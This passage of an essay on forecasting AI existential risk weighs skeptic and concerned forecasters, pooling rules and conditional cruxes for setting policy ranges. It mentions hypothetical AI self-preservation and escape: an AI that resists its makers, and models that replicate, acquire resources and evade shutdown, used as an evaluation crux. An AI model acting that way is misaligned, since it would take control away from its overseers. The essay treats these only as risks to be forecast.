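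Such strict standards delay agreement. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, and Cotra reckons that scientific consensus took about another eighty years. She thinks there is a serious chance that a similar delay would be fatal with AI. Researchers already struggle to keep up. One experiment found that AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow programmers down, but when researchers tried to repeat it with tools from late 2025, participants dropped out or changed what they worked on because they didn't want to be without AI. Even so, Cotra hopes scientists can agree on enough facts in time, partly because faster progress also gives them more to study.

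Her comparison helps to separate two uses of a probability. A ministry that wants to justify a law to people who reject the whole argument can't rely on a 20% estimate that nobody can check. A foundation or government choosing among research projects still has to compare them, even if it ignores the estimates. Spending nothing on prevention makes sense only if the risk is tiny or the precautions don't work, and a tiny risk is no easier to verify than a 20% one.

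A range is more useful here than a single number because it shows whether the case for a policy depends on siding with the concerned group. If a policy is worth its cost at 0.12%, the government can defend it without claiming to know that the risk is higher. If it is worth its cost only at 15%, the government has to accept the concerned group's estimate to defend it.

Harford doubts that exchanging such figures is a good way to start a conversation about AI, however reliable they are. Forecasts can also serve as small talk, a bid for attention or a way to build a reputation. He retells a story about a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. They may have got the total right, but they hadn't thought about whether people would want that power in mainframes, laptops or games consoles.

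The same could happen with a range for existential catastrophe. If the true risk is 10%, a government still has to know whether to worry most about engineered diseases, an AI that resists its makers, or a slow loss of control. This is a good reason to ask forecasters for separate scenarios. The government would still need probabilities, just as the mainframe company needed some idea of how likely laptops were.

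### Narrowing the range by weighing the groups

A reader who finds 0.12% to 20% too wide could put limits on how likely each group is to be right. If w is the weight on the concerned group, the weighted average of the two medians is

0.12% + w × 19.88%.

Each extra percentage point of weight adds about a fifth of a point to the risk. These are the results for several limits:

| Weight on the concerned group | Range for existential catastrophe |
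|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 0.12% to 20% |
| 1% to 50% | 0.32% to 10.1% |
| 10% to 50% | 2.1% to 10.1% |
| 10% to 75% | 2.1% to 15.0% |
| 25% to 75% | 5.1% to 15.0% |

Limiting the weights to between 10% and 50% narrows the range from 20 points to eight and cuts the ratio between its highest and lowest probabilities from 167 to less than five. Both limits therefore need a justification, even though they may seem moderate.

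An upper limit of 50% implies that nothing favours the concerned group. The near tie in overall accuracy supports that, but the experts' better forecasts of AI progress count against it if understanding progress helps in judging the danger. Both records come from the tournament's participants, most of whom weren't in the adversarial collaboration.

The lower limit is harder to defend. Someone who starts with even odds can only reach a 10% weight on the concerned group with evidence that is nine times as likely if the skeptics are right as if the concerned group is right. No accuracy record provides evidence nearly that strong. Someone could instead start with a lower prior, for example because predictions of disaster have often failed, but then the skeptics might ask why the weight shouldn't be 1%. The lower limit on the weight almost entirely determines the bottom of the new range, which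 falls from 2.1% to 0.32% if the limit drops from 10% to 1%.

A record on questions closer to the disputed one could justify limits like these. If both groups forecast smaller harms from AI for several years, and neither gave what happened more than nine times the probability the other did, a reader who began with even odds could keep the weight on the concerned group between 10% and 90%. An upper limit of 50% would require the skeptics to do at least as well as the concerned group.

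The result also depends on the pooling rule. If the reader averages log odds instead of probabilities, the same weights of 10% to 50% give a range of 0.2% to 1.7%, which is entirely below the earlier range of 2.1% to 10.1%. Someone who can't say which rule is appropriate would have to keep both ranges, which together cover 0.2% to 10.1% except for the gap between 1.7% and 2.1%.

### Narrowing the range by waiting for events

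The other way to narrow the range is to learn something. The participants' conditional forecasts show how far some events by 2030 would move each group's median, starting from the 0.10% and 25% with which they began the study:

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics | Concerned | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Forecasts at the start) | 0.10% | 25% | 24.9 | 250 |
| Evaluators find the three dangerous abilities | 1% | 25% | 24.0 | 25 |
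| Evaluators don't find them | 0.10% | 22.78% | 22.7 | 228 |
| AI causes two disasters of increasing size | 1.3% | 17% | 15.7 | 13 |
| Countries enforce a pause in AI research of at least six months | 0.09% | 9% | 8.9 | 100 |
| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 0.05% | 10% | 10.0 | 200 |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 0.10% | 2% | 1.9 | 20 |

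The study's best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group will find that AI models can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The ratio between the two sides' probabilities of catastrophe would be 228 if the answer is no and 25 if it is yes. But the gap would be slightly larger with a yes, at 24.0 percentage points instead of 22.7. So whether the finding would narrow the range depends on whether the range is measured as a ratio or a difference.

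Whether a positive finding would settle a decision depends on how high the risk must be for a precaution to be worth taking. The finding would settle the decision if that threshold is 0.5%, because both medians would then be higher, but not if it is 5%. If 2030 passes without a positive finding, the top of the range will fall by only about two percentage points.

Bad news mostly raises the bottom of the range, and good news mostly lowers the top. The event in the last row would have the largest effect in percentage points, bringing the medians within two points of each other. But both groups gave it only a 5% chance, and the concerned group would choose the experts who judge it. The two disasters would narrow the range on both measures, but the concerned group's answers about them were unstable.

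A resolved crux can also change how much weight each group deserves. The concerned group gave the evaluators' finding a 25% probability and the skeptics gave it 1%, so if the evaluators make that finding, the odds that the concerned group is right should rise 25-fold. Weights of 10% to 50% on that group then become 74% to 96%. Averaging the new medians of 1% and 25% with these weights gives a range of 18.6% to 24.1%.

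If the finding doesn't happen, the weights fall only to between 8% and 43%, and the range becomes 1.9% to 9.9%. An onlooker who uses weights should therefore expect the range to fall slightly if the finding doesn't happen, which is the more likely case, and to rise a great deal if it does. Someone who keeps an unweighted range would end up with 1% to 25% after a positive finding, and would learn nothing from which group had predicted it.

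This calculation assumes that the group that better predicts the finding is also more likely to be right about catastrophe. That is more plausible here than it was for economic growth, because the concerned group thinks these abilities would help cause a catastrophe. But a skeptic could have been wrong about the evaluators and still be right that people would keep such systems under control, so multiplying by 25 is probably too much.

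### Setting a range in practice

A reader could go about it like this:

1. Write down the outcome, the deadline and the probability at which the decision would change.
2. Take the ends from informed people who forecast that outcome for that date, and use group medians so that no single answer sets an end.
3. Check whether the threshold lies inside the range. If it doesn't, the disagreement makes no difference to this decision and there is no need to narrow anything. One skeptic thought that many decisions were like this, writing that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should get the same policy response as a 25% chance.
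4. If the threshold is inside, work out what would move the whole range to one side. For a threshold of 5% and a range of 0.12% to 20%, the question is whether the concerned group deserves more or less than about a quarter of the weight.
5. Narrow the range only for a reason that would have seemed good before you knew which way it would push the decision.
6. If no such reason turns up, decide on other grounds, such as whether you could reverse the decision later. Treat related decisions together, and choose an event or a date for looking at the range again.

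A range is probably too narrow if it leaves out a well-informed person's forecast and the only objection to that person is their conclusion. It is also too narrow if an equally defensible method gives an entirely different range, as the two pooling rules did with the same weights. One surprising event may push a sound range past its old limits, but if ordinary news does so repeatedly, the range was too narrow.

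The clearest sign that a range is too wide is that no evidence you could plausibly get before the decision would move the whole range to one side of the threshold. Another sign is that one or two people's answers set its upper or lower end. You can also compare the range with how you would bet. Someone who says their range is 0.12% to 20%, but would buy the $100 ticket for $1 without hesitation, is treating the risk as higher than 1% and should raise the lower end to match.
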